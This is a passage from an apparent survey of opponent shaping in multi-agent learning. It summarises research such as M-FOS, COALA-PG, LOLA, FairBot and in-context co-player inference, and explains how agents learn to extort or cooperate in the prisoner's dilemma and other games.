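The history has to cover the experience that the opponent learns from. Most learners average over a batch of episodes before each update, so a record of a single episode leaves out most of the experience that changed them. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) points out that the original M-FOS averaged over a batch of episodes at each update for this reason, although the M-FOS paper hardly discussed this.

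*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) shows that batches also affect how an agent should credit its own actions. Suppose the opponent learns from 100 parallel games. A generous move in one game has only about a hundredth of the weight in the opponent's next update, but that update changes the opponent's play in all 100 games. A method that counts the benefit only in later episodes of the same game captures 1% of it.

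COALA-PG credits each action with the remaining reward in its own episode and with the later rewards in all the parallel games. The agent's policy is a recurrent network that takes as input a history spanning many episodes, so it can detect how the opponent is changing without access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule. With the same network, agents trained by COALA-PG extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, whereas the group ended up defecting under M-FOS's update rule.

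*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that language models can be shaped too. Agents trained to influence a learning opponent earned an average of 0.98 per round in matching pennies, where equilibrium play averages zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, they had to encourage cooperation for longer when the opponent was initially inclined to defect.

### Policies that read other policies

If agents share their policies, other agents don't have to infer them, but neural networks are awkward to share. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* gives three reasons. A policy may have millions of parameters. Different parameters can produce the same behaviour, since the units in a hidden layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does. And if each network takes the other as input, each has to grow whenever the other does.

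The paper's alternative is to write policies as source code. A language model reads the opponent's program and writes a program in response, then revises it using error messages and the results of trial games. The agents take turns, so each responds to a fixed program.

This approach quickly reached the best joint action in three one-round coordination games. One was the Climb Game, in which actor-critic learners had settled on a joint action with a lower reward, with either kind of critic. But the language model's prompt also describes the game, so the model may have picked the best entry in the payoff table. In Level-Based Foraging, a task with many steps, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages.

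An agent's program shows what the agent will do now, but not how its developer will revise the program. Predicting the revisions would require the state to also include the language model, its prompt and the feedback it receives.

Programs that read each other can also reason in an endless loop as each tries to predict the other. Mathematical logic can avoid this in some cases. A program called FairBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which implies that an agent able to prove "if my cooperation is provable, then I cooperate" can prove that it cooperates. However, no general procedure can verify the behaviour of every program, and trivial differences in how a program is written can make the proof search fail.

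### When every agent models the others' learning

The enlarged process is stationary only if the other agents' learning rules are fixed. An agent that learns how to shape others gradually changes the rule by which it responds to them. If agent 2 does this too, agent 1 again faces a non-stationary process, because agent 2's learning rule is now changing as well as its policy.

One response is to model how the opponent models other agents. Foerster and colleagues tried a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that an ordinary LOLA agent averaged. They took this as a sign that agents had no incentive to keep adding levels of modelling. M-FOS later beat LOLA, which shows that a different kind of learner could still exploit LOLA.

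Lu and colleagues avoid the infinite regress by letting two M-FOS agents learn against each other by trial and error, without explicitly modelling each other's reasoning. They acknowledge that this is independent learning in the meta-game, which is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. To address this, they first train M-FOS only against naive learners, then gradually replace these with other M-FOS agents. Pairs trained this way cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average reward of −1.01.

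Meulemans and colleagues' analysis helps explain why the naive learners matter. An agent that meets naive learners discovers that its actions change their later behaviour, so it learns to extort cooperation from them. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In those groups, no agent could watch another learn within its own history, so each again faced a non-stationary problem.

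The same reasoning explains why LOLA can succeed despite a false assumption. Each LOLA agent models the other as a naive learner that starts from the other's current parameters, although the other also uses LOLA. After a few simulated updates, this naive learner still resembles the real opponent, and the agents learn to cooperate. With many simulated updates the resemblance is lost, and Meulemans and colleagues found that both agents then try to extort each other and earn little.

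Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas without using separate naive learners. Each agent played half its games against another learning network and half against a random fixed policy, and had to infer its opponent's type from the moves. The agents learned to adapt to each opponent within a game. This made them open to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other again led to cooperation.

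The network adapts by updating its memory while its weights stay fixed. Within one game, such an opponent is therefore a fixed policy with a memory, and its choices depend only on the joint history.

Telling the agents more about their opponents made the outcome worse. When Weis and colleagues gave the agents the policy of each fixed opponent and marked which opponents were learners, the agents ended up defecting. They no longer needed to adapt during the game, so their opponents had no adaptation to shape.

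The results come from a single two-player game and small networks. When Weis and colleagues trained pairs of extorters separately to study the mechanism, the pairs trained with one of the two algorithms sometimes returned to defection after a period of cooperation. The weights also continue to change from one game to the next, so each agent's environment is still non-stationary over a whole training run.
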